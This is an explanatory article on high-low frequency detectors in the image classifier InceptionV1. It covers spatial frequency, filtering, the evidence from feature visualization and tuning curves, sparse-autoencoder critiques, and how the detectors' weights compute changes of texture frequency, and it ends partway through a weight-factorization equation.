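# High-low frequency detectors and the spatial frequencies that image classifiers rely on

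## What is spatial frequency, and how does an image network process a picture?

High-low frequency detectors are small components of image-classifying neural networks that respond where fine, sharp detail on one side of a patch meets smooth or blurred content on the other. This transition often marks the edge of an object, because a camera focused on a bird, for example, tends to blur the background. Later parts of the network use the detectors as one sign of a boundary. The detectors are part of a broader subject, which covers the spatial frequencies image classifiers depend on and how badly disturbances at different frequencies affect them.

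### Waves in a picture

Spatial frequency is how often brightness or colour alternates across an image. In a sharply focused photograph of a bird's breast feathers, light barbs and dark gaps alternate every few pixels, dozens of times across the frame, so the image is rich in high spatial frequencies. A lawn photographed far behind the point of focus has little except low frequencies, because the blades blur into a green surface that lightens and darkens only once or twice across the frame. In focus, the same lawn would have as much high-frequency detail as the feathers, so frequency content depends on the lens and the viewing distance as well as on the object.

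The two-dimensional Fourier transform makes this exact. It rewrites a picture as a sum of waves, each one a pattern of soft parallel stripes that covers the entire frame. For a square greyscale picture N pixels wide, the brightness at column x and row y is

brightness(x, y) = sum over all (u, v) of A(u, v) · cos(2π(ux + vy)/N + φ(u, v))

Here u and v are the numbers of cycles the wave completes across the width and down the height of the picture. The wave's frequency is √(u² + v²) cycles per image, so a wave with u = 3 and v = 4 has a frequency of 5 cycles per image. Its stripes run at right angles to the arrow (u, v). The amplitude A is the strength of the contrast between light and dark stripes, and the phase φ is how far the stripes are shifted to one side. The term with u = v = 0 has no stripes and gives the picture's mean brightness. For a colour picture, the calculation runs separately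 on the red, green and blue values. Charts of the result usually put zero frequency at the centre and finer waves farther out. Fourier heat maps, which plot a network's error for each wave, use the same layout.

The transform loses no information. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, gives the example of a row of 18 pixels, which 18 wave coefficients describe just as completely. However, the transform changes which information is easy to read off. A pixel has an exact place but no particular frequency, and a wave is the opposite. Rotating a photograph by half a turn changes only the phases of its waves. Every amplitude stays the same, even though the sharp and blurred sides have swapped places. The textbook chapter *Advanced Image Representation* explains that phase holds the arrangement that makes an image recognisable. The amplitudes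 of a whole photograph can therefore show that it contains fine detail somewhere, but not that the detail lies to the left of a blur. Finding that out requires measuring frequency within a small patch.

Researchers give spatial frequency either in cycles per image or as a wavelength in pixels, and the conversion is simple:

wavelength = image width / cycles

A wave of 28 cycles across 224 pixels has a wavelength of 8 pixels. The finest wave that a row of pixels can hold has a wavelength of 2, one light pixel and one dark, which makes 112 cycles for a picture 224 pixels wide and 128 for the 256-pixel pictures that Field used. A finer wave does not vanish when a camera samples it. It turns into a coarser one: at whole-pixel positions, a cosine wave of 4/3 pixels has exactly the same values as one of 4 pixels. (Along the diagonal the limit is a little higher, because a checkerboard has its stripes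 √2 pixels apart.)

Converting cycles per image to pixels matters when comparing experiments that use pictures of different sizes. Twelve cycles per image is a wavelength of about 19 pixels in a 224-pixel photograph, which is rather coarse, but about 2.7 pixels in a 32-pixel thumbnail, which is close to the finest detail possible.

### Low-pass and high-pass filtering

Low-pass filtering blurs an image by removing its high spatial frequencies and keeping the low ones. A simple low-pass filter moves along a row and replaces each pixel's value with a quarter of its left neighbour's value, plus half of its own, plus a quarter of its right neighbour's. The three weights (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) form a kernel, which the textbook chapter *Blur Filters* recommends for removing fine noise and for shrinking pictures to half size.

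Its effect on any wave follows in two lines. Let the wave be cos(ωn) at pixel n, with ω = 2π/wavelength. The two neighbours add up to 2 cos(ω) cos(ωn), so the output is

(1/2 + 1/2 cos ω) · cos(ωn) = cos²(ω/2) · cos(ωn)

The same wave comes out with its amplitude multiplied by cos²(ω/2), the kernel's gain at that frequency. A constant row has ω = 0 and a gain of 1, so it passes unchanged. A wave with a period of 8 pixels keeps about 85% of its amplitude. One with a period of 4 pixels keeps half, so the values 1, 0, −1, 0 become 1/2, 0, −1/2, 0. One with a period of 2 pixels, 1, −1, 1, −1, becomes zero. Blurring twice multiplies the gains, so the 4-pixel wave keeps a quarter of its amplitude.

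Some averages are less clean low-pass filters than this kernel. *Blur Filters* contrasts it with the plain average of three neighbouring pixels, which removes a wave with a 3-pixel wavelength but lets the finer 2-pixel wave through at a third of its amplitude, with light and dark swapped.

High-pass filtering keeps the high frequencies instead, and the easiest way to do it is to subtract the blurred picture from the original. With the kernel above, this gives a gain of 1 − cos²(ω/2), or sin²(ω/2), so flat regions go to zero and the finest stripes keep their full contrast. Outlines remain too, because a sharp edge is a sum of waves of many frequencies whose phases line up at one place. High frequencies therefore include outlines as well as texture, and a low-pass filter softens the outline of the bird along with its feathers.

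Experiments on classifiers often need to separate frequencies more sharply than a small kernel can. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, take the Fourier transform of a picture and draw a circle of radius r around zero frequency. They keep the waves inside the circle for a low-frequency picture and the waves outside it for a high-frequency one, then transform each part back into pixels. On 32-pixel images, the low-frequency picture keeps wavelengths of 8 pixels and longer at r = 4. At r = 12 it keeps wavelengths down to about 2.7 pixels, which includes most of what a person would call detail.

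### The spectrum of ordinary photographs

In photographs, low-frequency waves usually have more contrast than high-frequency ones. Field digitised six scenes from England and Greece, with no buildings or roads in them, and found that amplitude fell roughly as 1/f, where f is the spatial frequency. Power is amplitude squared, so it fell roughly as 1/f², dropping to about a quarter each time the frequency doubled. Ruderman and Bialek, in *Statistics of Natural Images*, photographed woods in New Jersey and measured an exponent of 1.81 instead of 2, which divides the power by about 3.5 at each doubling. They attribute the regular fall to scenes containing objects at all distances, so that no one size stands out in the image. The rule describes collections of scenes better than single pictures, and Field names a field of grass and the night sky as exceptions.

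Fine waves are faint individually but carry a lot of energy together. The number of waves between one frequency and its double grows with f², which cancels the 1/f² fall in the power of each wave. As Field points out, under an exact 1/f² law the band from 4 to 8 cycles holds as much total energy as the band from 2 to 4. Removing the top octave of a photograph with a low-pass filter therefore takes away a substantial share of its contrast, even where a viewer barely notices the loss. White noise has equal power at every frequency, so a moderate amount added to a photograph drowns out the faint fine waves but has little effect on the coarse ones.

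### Convolutional layers

A convolutional network applies the same operation as the blur kernel, over and over, with weights that come from training. At each position of the image, a unit multiplies the values in a small window by its weights and adds them up, together with a constant b:

a = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The weights stay the same as the window moves across the image. Each set of weights, together with the map of outputs it produces, is one output channel of the layer, which researchers call a unit. A layer has many units. In the first layer, the window covers the three colour values of each pixel, so a window of 7 by 7 pixels needs 147 weights. In later layers, the window covers the outputs of all the units in the previous layer.

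The network then passes the sum a through the rectified linear function, or ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. This step makes depth useful, because without it a stack of convolutions would amount to a single larger linear filter, which can only rescale and shift a wave.

A unit's receptive field is the patch of the image that can affect its output at one position. Receptive fields grow with depth. For example, a 3 by 3 window over the outputs of another 3 by 3 window depends on 5 by 5 pixels. They grow faster when the network reduces the number of positions, either by moving the window two steps at a time or by max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

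### The first five layers of InceptionV1

Researchers have studied high-low frequency detectors most closely in InceptionV1. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced this network as GoogLeNet for that year's ImageNet competition. It takes a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, passes it through 22 layers with trained weights, applies ReLU after every convolution, and outputs a score for each of 1,000 classes. The first five layers contain 1,056 units. The receptive fields below follow from the window sizes and steps listed in that paper.

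| Layer | Window | Units | Grid of positions | Receptive field, in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7×7, in steps of two pixels | 64 | 112×112 | 7 |
| conv2d1 | 1×1 | 64 | 56×56 | 11 |
| conv2d2 | 3×3 | 192 | 56×56 | 19 |
| mixed3a | 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 in parallel | 256 | 28×28 | up to 59 |
| mixed3b | 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 in parallel | 480 | 28×28 | up to 91 |

Max pooling halves the grid before conv2d1 and again before mixed3a. The two "mixed" layers are Inception modules, which give the network its name. Each module applies several window sizes to the same input in parallel, alongside a pooling branch, and joins the outputs into one layer. Units within a mixed layer therefore have receptive fields of different sizes.

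Most units in conv2d0 are either Gabor filters, which respond to a short edge or a few stripes at one orientation, or detectors of contrast between two colours. Many units in conv2d1 also respond to edges and stripes of one orientation, but depend less on their exact position or on which side is dark. In conv2d2, about a quarter of the units respond to single lines, and others respond to tiny curves, corners, colours, and coarse or fine textures. High-low frequency detectors appear in mixed3a, along with detectors for longer curves, small circles and the absence of colour. Units in mixed3b respond to object boundaries, more complex shapes built from curves, patches of fur and crude heads, though many others in the layer are hard to describe simply.

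People gave these labels to the units after looking at the images that excite the units and the weights that connect them. They chose some labels after long study and others after a few minutes' inspection.

Wavelength and receptive field together limit what each layer can measure. A conv2d0 unit has a patch 7 pixels wide, which is less than one cycle of an 8-pixel wave. It can register the slope of such a wave but cannot distinguish a repeating pattern from a single gradual edge. A mixed3a unit with a 59-pixel patch can fit about seven cycles, or three cycles on one side and a very different pattern on the other.

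### Datasets and damaged images

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and its competition version has 1,000 classes, some as similar as the Siberian husky and the Eskimo dog. CIFAR-10 is a much smaller set of colour pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. A CIFAR-10 image can hold at most 16 cycles across its width, so the "high frequencies" in a CIFAR-10 result would be fairly coarse in a full ImageNet photograph if measured only in cycles per image.

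Common corruptions are ordinary kinds of image damage, such as noise, blur, fog or lowered contrast. The standard test for them is ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with 15 types of damage, each at five strengths.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, often too faint for a person to notice, that an attacker computes to make a network misclassify it. Wang and colleagues use the usual measure of resistance, which counts an image as a success only if the network correctly classifies every altered version within a fixed distance ε of the original. When they trained networks against such attacks, they set ε to 8/255, a shift of at most 8 steps on the 0 to 255 brightness scale.

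## What do high-low frequency detectors respond to, and how is this known?

Fifteen of the 256 units in mixed3a, the fourth layer of InceptionV1, fire when one side of their receptive field contains high spatial frequencies (fine detail) and the other side contains low ones (smooth areas). Schubert, Voss and colleagues described this family in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), after a systematic survey of the network's early layers. Each unit responds to a different orientation of this pattern. One fires when the detail is on the left and the smooth area on the right, another when the detail is on top, and others cover the remaining directions around the circle.

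Schubert and colleagues describe the detectors' weights as a 1×1 convolution followed by a 3×3 one. This places the detectors in the layer's 3×3 branch, where receptive fields are 43 pixels across; only the 5×5 branch reaches 59 pixels. A wave longer than 43 pixels can't complete a cycle within the detector's receptive field and appears there as a gentle gradient, so "low frequency" in practice includes blur and smooth shading.

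*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) first described the units in print in March 2020. It opened the Circuits thread, a series of articles in the online journal *Distill* that tried to explain InceptionV1 unit by unit. Olah and colleagues chose high-low frequency detectors as their example of a feature that people would not guess in advance, and they admit that the units confused them at first. This matters because researchers who study single units might only recognise features they already had in mind. In December 2020, *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) used the same units to illustrate how a network learns rotated copies of one feature.

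Units 245, 93, 392 and 301 in mixed4a, two layers after mixed3a, are larger versions of these detectors. Receptive fields in mixed4a reach 171 pixels. The evidence below concerns the fifteen mixed3a units, which Schubert and colleagues examined with three methods.

### Feature visualization

A feature visualization is a synthetic image that activates one unit as strongly as possible. The procedure starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's output, adjusts all the pixels to raise that output, and repeats. Schubert and colleagues argue that this establishes a causal link, since every change to the noise is there because it raised the unit's output. For high-low frequency detectors, the result is a busy, fine pattern on one side and a smooth one on the other.

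A single picture shows only one way to excite a unit. To find others, researchers can generate several pictures at once and reward them for differing from each other. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, do this by calculating a matrix for each picture:

G(i, j) = sum over all positions of output(i) · output(j)

Here i and j are any two units in a layer. G records which units are active together but not where in the picture, so it mostly describes texture. The diversity term is the negative sum of the cosine similarities between the matrices of every pair of different pictures. The procedure maximises this term together with the output of the unit under study.

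The diversity term can correct a wrong first impression of what a unit responds to. The plain visualization of unit 143 in mixed4a looks like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. Some of the diverse versions have no eyes, and photographs confirmed that the unit mostly responds to fur texture or anything similar, such as a spoon with a fur-like surface. For unit 55 in mixed4e, the diverse visualizations showed cats, foxes and cars, which have no obvious feature in common.

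Schubert and colleagues show a varied set of pictures optimized to excite unit 136 in mixed3a. All of them contrast a high-frequency side with a low-frequency side. Because the optimization also rewards differences in texture, this is good evidence that the unit responds to a difference in frequency and not to one particular pattern. It is weaker evidence that nothing else excites the unit, because the procedure looks for strong responses and might never produce a different kind of stimulus with a moderate effect. Results for one unit also may not hold for all fifteen.

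The technique also alters the frequencies in the picture, which complicates any claim about frequency. Unrestrained optimisation tends to fill the picture with meaningless high-frequency noise. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert attribute part of this to pooling and to convolutions that move several pixels at a time, both of which leave checkerboard patterns in the calculated pixel changes. Common remedies penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the picture at every step, which also suppresses genuine fine detail. Another remedy adjusts waves instead of pixels, after rescaling all frequencies to equal energy. With any of these remedies, a visualization is a poor guide to exactly which frequencies excite a unit most. However, the remedies treat the whole frame alike, so they cannot explain why the detail gathers on one side, or why that side differs from unit to unit.

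In the visualizations, the high-frequency sides show only greens and magentas. Schubert and colleagues suspect this is because the earlier units that supply the high-frequency signal also respond slightly to bright versions of those colours.

### The photographs that excite the units most

Schubert and colleagues also searched the ImageNet training photographs for the crops that produce the highest outputs. For unit 136, many of these show a sharp, textured object in front of a blurred background, such as the lattice of a microphone, the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head, or the rubber dots on a ThinkPad's pointing stick. The unit therefore responds to real photographs as well as synthetic patterns. However, focus, texture, distance and the object itself all change at the same place in these crops, so they do not show which change causes the response.

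Other crops among the strongest help separate these factors. One shows the brushed metal of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen, two parts of the same object. Another shows the text of a watermark, which has no depth and lies on top of the photo. In both, fine detail still meets a smooth area.

For this reason, Schubert and colleagues do not regard the units as boundary detectors. The units often fire at the edge of an object, but also where frequency changes and no object ends. A boundary can also occur without a change in frequency, as when two equally sharp, equally textured objects are side by side. A true boundary detector therefore needs other cues as well, and units in mixed3b combine several.

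The crops that activate a unit most strongly are a very small sample of its behaviour. Each unit in mixed3a produces 784 outputs per photograph, one for every position on a 28 by 28 grid, and later layers receive all of them. Most are far below the maximum, and moderate outputs could have different causes from the strongest ones. Olah and colleagues looked at moderate responses from curve detectors and mostly found imperfect curves or curves at a slightly different angle. For high-low frequency detectors, Schubert and colleagues describe only the strongest responses.

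Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, uses a simple method that could fill this gap. Gorton warns that top examples alone can create an illusion of understanding, and so divides the range from zero to the maximum output into ten equal intervals and samples photographs at random from each. Applying the same method to the fifteen units would show how far down that range the frequency explanation holds.

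### Synthetic tuning curves

A tuning curve, a standard tool in neuroscience, shows how a cell's response changes as the experimenter varies one property of a stimulus. To measure tuning curves for these units, Schubert and colleagues drew images with fine waves on one side and coarse waves on the other. They rotated the images through a full circle, varied the ratio between the two frequencies, and recorded each unit's response to every combination. Each unit responded clearly to a limited range of orientations, and the fifteen ranges together covered all 360 degrees. Even spacing would put the units 24 degrees apart, but Schubert and colleagues give no figures for the spacing or for the width of each range.

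Rotating the stimulus moves the detail without adding or removing any. A unit that fires before a half turn but not after it must therefore depend on where the detail is, since a unit that responded to fine texture anywhere in its receptive field would fire both times. Varying the frequency ratio provides a similar check, because the two sides become alike as the ratio approaches 1.

Tuning curves also avoid the main weaknesses of the other two methods. They involve no optimisation that could introduce noise, and the stimuli contain no objects, camera blur or differences in distance that could be confused with frequency. However, they only cover the stimuli the experimenter thought to include. Images that vary only in angle and frequency ratio cannot show how the units respond to a plain step in brightness, a change of colour or a face.

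Olah and colleagues describe a related test in which researchers rotate real images that excite one unit and check that the other units in the family begin to fire at the expected angles. The Circuits researchers did this for curve detectors. For the high-low family, the rotation results of Schubert and colleagues come from synthetic images, so they establish the pattern in a cleaner setting than the network normally works in.

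### Criticism of feature visualization

Of the three methods, feature visualization has the most critics. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the visualizations help people predict how a unit in InceptionV1 will respond. Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly excited a unit, each with a square patch covering a different place, and had to choose the copy that would still excite the unit more. Some participants had nine feature visualizations to guide them. Others had photographs that excited the unit, a mixture of both, photographs with everything blurred except the important region, or no guidance. The participants were 323 people recruited online and two of the researchers, who took part as experts.

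With feature visualizations, people chose correctly about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They scored between 66% and 67% with other kinds of guidance, and 60% with none. The visualizations therefore helped a little, but no more than ordinary photographs did. In an earlier laboratory study by the same group, people were asked which of two photographs would excite a unit more, and photographs helped them more than visualizations did.

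These results provide little evidence about high-low frequency detectors in particular. They are averages over units from nine layers, and the difficulty varied from unit to unit. The patch was also 90 pixels wide, more than twice the width of a high-low detector's receptive field, so it would often hide everything that affects the unit at a given position. The task therefore tests whether people can locate the part of a photograph that excites the unit, not whether they can tell if frequency or some other property of that part excites it.

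The experiment weakens the argument that a visualization is trustworthy because every pixel in it has a causal effect. The pixels may well cause the response, but a person still has to work out which aspect of them matters, and the participants were not very good at that. Zimmermann and colleagues also point out that knowing where a function reaches its maximum is not enough to determine its values elsewhere. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos et al., 2023) also questions how reliable feature visualizations are.

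Several other kinds of evidence support the case for high-low frequency detectors, which would be weak if it rested on these pictures alone. Olah and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence for curve detectors and say that all seven can be adapted to the high-low family. The table compares their evidence for curve detectors with Schubert and colleagues' evidence for high-low frequency detectors.

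| Kind of evidence | Curve detectors (Olah and colleagues) | High-low frequency detectors (Schubert and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Curves | Fine pattern beside a smooth one; diverse pictures for unit 136 |
| Photographs | Strong and moderate responses | Strongest responses only |
| Synthetic images | Various angles, curvatures and backgrounds | Various angles and frequency ratios |
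| Rotation | Rotated photographs | Rotated synthetic images |
| Weights from earlier layers | A recognisable procedure for detecting curves | High-frequency inputs on one side, low-frequency inputs on the other |
| Use in later layers | Circles, spirals and curved surfaces | Mainly object boundaries |
| Imitation of the units with hand-set weights | Yes | None |

The weights are particularly useful against the criticism of feature visualization because they belong to the network and do not depend on any picture. Earlier units that respond to high frequencies excite each detector from one side and inhibit it from the other, while units that respond to low frequencies do the opposite. This arrangement should produce the directional responses seen in the tuning curves, and a flaw in the visualization procedure could not have created it. Visualizations did help Schubert and colleagues recognise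 which earlier units respond to which frequencies, but they then checked the two groups with synthetic waves.

There is strong evidence that a change of frequency in the right direction makes these units fire, but weaker evidence that nothing else does. Even with seven kinds of evidence for curve detectors, Olah and colleagues accept that those units might respond to a rare second stimulus, and high-low frequency detectors have been tested less thoroughly.

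### Are single units the right thing to study?

These tests all assume that one unit corresponds to one feature. A network may instead represent a feature with a combination of units, while each unit contributes to several features. Researchers call this superposition, and it is a likely reason why some units respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, cites the high-low frequency detectors as an example of a rotated family, but notes that analysis of individual neurons "is no longer favoured".

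The most common alternative is a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that rewrites a layer's outputs in terms of features. If x is the list of outputs at one position in the image, the autoencoder approximates it as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed combination of units, each f is the strength of that feature at this position, and b is a constant. Training rewards an accurate approximation but penalises large strengths, so only a few features are active at a time. There are usually many more features than units, and for mixed3a, Gorton used eight times as many.

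In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton applied this method to each of the first five layers. Some of the resulting features responded to curves at angles where no single unit did. Others separated responses that a unit had mixed. For example, unit 376 in mixed3b, which receives input from the high-low frequency detectors, responds to boundaries, and more strongly to those with fur on one side. The autoencoder split this unit into a general boundary feature and one specific to fur.

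Similar discoveries are possible in the high-low family, such as features at angles between those of the fifteen units, or a unit that combines a change of frequency with a particular colour. Gorton does not report on the family, even though the mixed3a autoencoder covered the 3×3 branch, which contains these units. Studying one branch may not be enough, because when Gorton later trained an autoencoder on all the branches of mixed3b together, many of its features seemed to be spread across several branches.

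Gorton's later method, the group crosscoder, would suit this question well, but Gorton ran it on mixed3b, the layer after the one that contains the fifteen units. The method is a variant of the sparse autoencoder that learns from a layer's responses to 16 rotations of each image and their mirror images, so it can find rotated copies of a feature automatically. It correctly distinguished curves, which match themselves only after a full turn, from a line, which matches itself after half a turn. A high-low frequency detector should behave like a curve, because half a turn swaps its two sides.

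Bozoukov's *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) studied layers mixed4a to mixed4e and found features for colours, animal parts, animals in particular poses and dog breeds. The results do not include the larger high-low frequency detectors in mixed4a. Sparse autoencoders have therefore neither confirmed nor overturned Schubert and colleagues' account of single units.

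Dividing the family into more features also may not bring researchers closer to what the network represents. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes a test on artificial data in which every point lay on a circle. Autoencoders could slightly improve their training score by covering the circle with more features, each active on a shorter arc. The circle has no such divisions, so in a case like this the number of features depends on the size of the autoencoder.

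Something similar seems to happen with curves in InceptionV1. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) built autoencoders whose basic element is a block of several directions instead of a single direction. One 16-dimensional block stayed active for curves at every angle and reproduced the whole family. As a curve rotated through a full circle, components that repeat once, twice and three times per turn accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance in the block's output. Fel and colleagues conclude that the curve units and Gorton's curve features are both fragments of one continuous representation of angle.

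The high-low frequency detectors could well be fragments of this kind too. The direction of a frequency change also varies continuously around a circle, and all the detectors draw on the same two groups of earlier units. If so, the number of detectors, fifteen, would only reflect how finely the network samples the circle, and a frequency change at an in-between angle would partly activate two neighbouring units. This is only an analogy for now, because Fel and colleagues' experiment on InceptionV1 rotated curves, not frequency boundaries.

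## How does a network compute a change of spatial frequency?

Detecting a change of frequency takes two stages of filtering with a nonlinear step between them. A row of eight pixels can show why. The values below give each pixel's brightness relative to mid-grey, with negative values darker and positive values lighter. The left half has fine stripes and the right half has a gentle gradient.

| | Left half | Right half |
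|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | +1, −1, +1, −1 | −0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 |
| Mean brightness | 0 | 0 |
| Differences between neighbours | −2, +2, −2 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Mean absolute difference | 2 | 0.2 |

Both halves of the row average zero, so a filter that adds the left half and subtracts the right half outputs zero. Other linear filters do respond to this row, but their response depends on where the light stripes fall. For example, the weights (1, −1, 1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0) match the stripes and give an output of 4. If the stripes shift by one pixel, to −1, +1, −1, +1, the same filter gives −4, even though the boundary has not moved.

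No choice of weights avoids this, because swapping light and dark reverses the sign of every pixel value, and so of any weighted sum of them, but leaves the boundary in place. If we ignore the constant b, a ReLU unit that computes one weighted sum of pixels can't fire for both versions of the picture.

The solution is to measure the size of each difference and ignore its sign. The mean absolute difference is 2 on the left and 0.2 on the right, and subtracting the right from the left gives 1.8 for both the picture and its negative. The signs have to be removed before averaging, because the signed differences average −0.67 on the left and 0.2 on the right, and both averages change sign in the negative.

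### Filter-rectify-filter

Vision scientists use the same steps, which they call filter-rectify-filter, to explain how people see second-order boundaries. These boundaries are marked by a change of texture, contrast or spatial frequency rather than mean brightness. *Inconsistent channel bandwidth estimates suggest winner-take-all nonlinearity in second-order vision* (Westrick, Henry and Landy, 2013) describes the scheme as the standard model. A first filter responds to a fine texture. Rectification then removes the sign of the filter's output, which gives a map of how strong the texture is at each place. A second, coarser filter responds to a pattern in that map, such as a strong left side and a weak right side.

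The scheme is close to a small neural network, as *Distinguishing shadows from surface boundaries using local achromatic cues* points out. In *Modeling second-order boundary perception*, DiMattina and Baker (2019) built such a network and fitted it to the judgements of seven people, who decided whether each boundary between high-contrast and low-contrast texture leaned 45 degrees left or right. The model's first stage was a fixed bank of small Gabor filters, and the second-stage weights were chosen to best reproduce those judgements.

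The fitted weights formed a step at the boundary and kept roughly the same strength across each side. People apparently used all of both regions, which is the best strategy for the task. When they had to detect a tilt of only 6 or 7 degrees from vertical, they relied instead on the texture close to the boundary. The boundaries in these experiments differed in contrast, so the results support the general scheme but do not test frequency boundaries.

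Westrick and colleagues found that the simplest version of the scheme does not fit all the human data. Three observers, two of whom co-wrote the paper, judged the direction of broad bands of texture while noise disturbed the bands. A second filter tuned to the width of the bands should ignore noise that varies much more finely than they do, but this noise still made the task harder. A second experiment found that the filters had a preferred width. Westrick and colleagues suggest that an extra nonlinear step, which selects the strongest response, could reconcile the two results. Filter-rectify-filter is therefore the minimum needed to detect a second-order boundary, and a visual system may use additional steps.

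### How ReLU units supply the absolute value

ReLU discards negative values, whereas rectification in this scheme has to keep their size. Two ReLU units with opposite weights can do this together, because for any number a

|a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a)

In the row of pixels, one unit subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, and a second unit does the opposite. On the stripes, the first unit outputs 0, 2, 0 and the second outputs 2, 0, 2, which add up to 2, 2, 2. On the gradient, the first outputs 0.2 at every step and the second outputs zero. Each unit covers the gaps left by the other. The whole calculation is then

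detail(n) = ReLU(x(n+1) − x(n)) + ReLU(x(n) − x(n+1))

output = ReLU(mean detail on the left − mean detail on the right)

This gives 1.8 for the row and zero for its mirror image, so the output depends on polarity, meaning which side holds the fine detail. A second unit with the two sides swapped would fire for the mirror image.

Trained networks contain pairs of opposite filters. In *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016) matched each filter in AlexNet with the filter in the same layer that was most nearly its opposite. In the first layer, these pairs were much closer to true opposites than pairs matched the same way among random filters. The effect faded in deeper layers.

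Shang and colleagues suggest that networks learn both filters in each pair because ReLU discards each filter's negative outputs. To test this, they replaced ReLU with a function that outputs both ReLU(a) and ReLU(−a), so that one filter could replace a pair. The pairs disappeared, which is consistent with their explanation. On CIFAR-10, a network with this function and half as many filters had an average error of 9.4%, compared with 10.2% for the original, and had half as many trained weights.

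Replacing ReLU with the absolute value gave an average error of 10.3% on CIFAR-10, no better than the original, and did not match the best networks on ImageNet. This is probably because the sign of a response is often useful, for example for telling a light object on a dark background from a dark object on a light one. A pair of ReLU units preserves the sign, and a later layer can ignore it by adding the two outputs.

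In InceptionV1, Gabor filters in conv2d0 almost always come in pairs that are negatives of each other. Many units in conv2d1 add the outputs of both filters in a pair, so they depend little on which side of an edge is dark. The fine-texture and coarse-texture units of conv2d2 build on these conv2d1 units.

The 3×3 window of a mixed3a unit then acts as the second filter. Adjacent positions in the window are 8 pixels apart, and each covers a patch of the picture 27 pixels wide. The left and right columns compare patches whose centres are 16 pixels apart, so the patches overlap by 11 pixels. With only three columns, a detector can't weight the texture near a boundary very differently from the texture farther away, which people did in DiMattina and Baker's experiments.

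### Two groups of inputs

The weights of the high-low frequency detectors follow this plan, with one group of inputs for high frequencies and another for low ones. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert et al.) shows both groups in the connections from conv2d2 to unit 110 in mixed3a. One group excites the detector from the left side of its window and inhibits it from the right, and the other does the reverse.

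Each of the other detectors has a similar division, rotated to a different angle. Schubert and colleagues were surprised that the two groups contain the same conv2d2 units in every detector.

The weights in each column of the window roughly follow the proportions 1, 2, 1. Schubert and colleagues compare this to the Sobel filter, a standard edge filter in image processing whose columns are (1, 2, 1), (0, 0, 0) and (−1, −2, −1). The Sobel filter is applied to pixels and finds places where brightness changes from left to right. A detector with similar weights finds places where the amount of fine texture changes.

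The row of pixels needed only one measure, the amount of fine detail. The detectors use two because that measure alone is ambiguous. Faint stripes with values 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 have a mean absolute difference of 0.2, the same as the gentle gradient. Blurring with the kernel (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) changes the two middle pixels of the stripes to 0 but leaves those of the gradient at −0.1 and 0.1. A second group of units that responds to coarse patterns can therefore distinguish a smooth, shaded surface from a faint fine texture.

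Even with both measures, a change of contrast could produce the same response as a change of frequency. If strong fine stripes meet faint stripes of the same width, the high-frequency units respond much more on one side than on the other, and this alone might make a detector fire. The tuning curves described earlier do not show whether this happens, because Schubert and colleagues did not vary the contrast.

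### Where the orientation comes from

Each detector responds to frequency changes in one direction, and *High-Low Frequency Detectors* considers two explanations for this. Under the "Equivariant→Equivariant" hypothesis, conv2d2 already contains units that respond to a frequency change in a particular direction, and mixed3a refines them or passes them on. Under the "Invariant→Equivariant" hypothesis, conv2d2 only measures how much high or low frequency there is at each place, and the direction comes from how the mixed3a weights arrange these measurements in space. Units are equivariant here if they are rotated copies of one another, and a unit is invariant if rotation makes little difference to its response.

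Of the two explanations, the weights fit the one in which conv2d2 only measures frequency. The detectors share the same inputs, and only the spatial pattern of the weights rotates from one detector to the next. If conv2d2 contained directional units, each detector would have its own inputs. A detector for detail on the left would draw mainly on left-facing units, and a detector for detail on top would draw mainly on upward-facing ones.

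Curve detectors are connected differently from high-low frequency detectors. Olah and colleagues traced the connections between small curve detectors in one layer and larger ones in the next, using four detectors in each layer, oriented at right angles to one another. Each small detector excites the larger detector with the same orientation and inhibits the one with the opposite orientation. The larger curve detectors therefore differ in which inputs excite them as well as in the positions where those inputs do so, while detectors in the high-low family differ only in the positions.

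Olah and colleagues describe the high-low arrangement as probably the simplest way to build a rotated family. InceptionV1 also uses it for at least one other property, the presence of colour. Some units respond to colour on one side and black and white on the other, and they too are built from two groups of earlier units, one for colour in general and one for its absence. Comparing the two sides of a patch therefore seems to be a general method in this network.

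### Factoring the weights

Sorting weights into groups by eye is open to wishful thinking, so Schubert and colleagues also used a matrix factorization. They took the weights from conv2d2 to six of the detectors. Let W(p, d, c) be the weight from conv2d2 unit c, at position p in the window, to detector d. With nine positions, six detectors and 192 conv2d2 units, these weights form a matrix with 54 rows and 192 columns, or 10,368 numbers. The factorization approximates it as

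W(p, d, c) ≈ S₁(p, d) · H(c) + S₂(p, d) · L(c)

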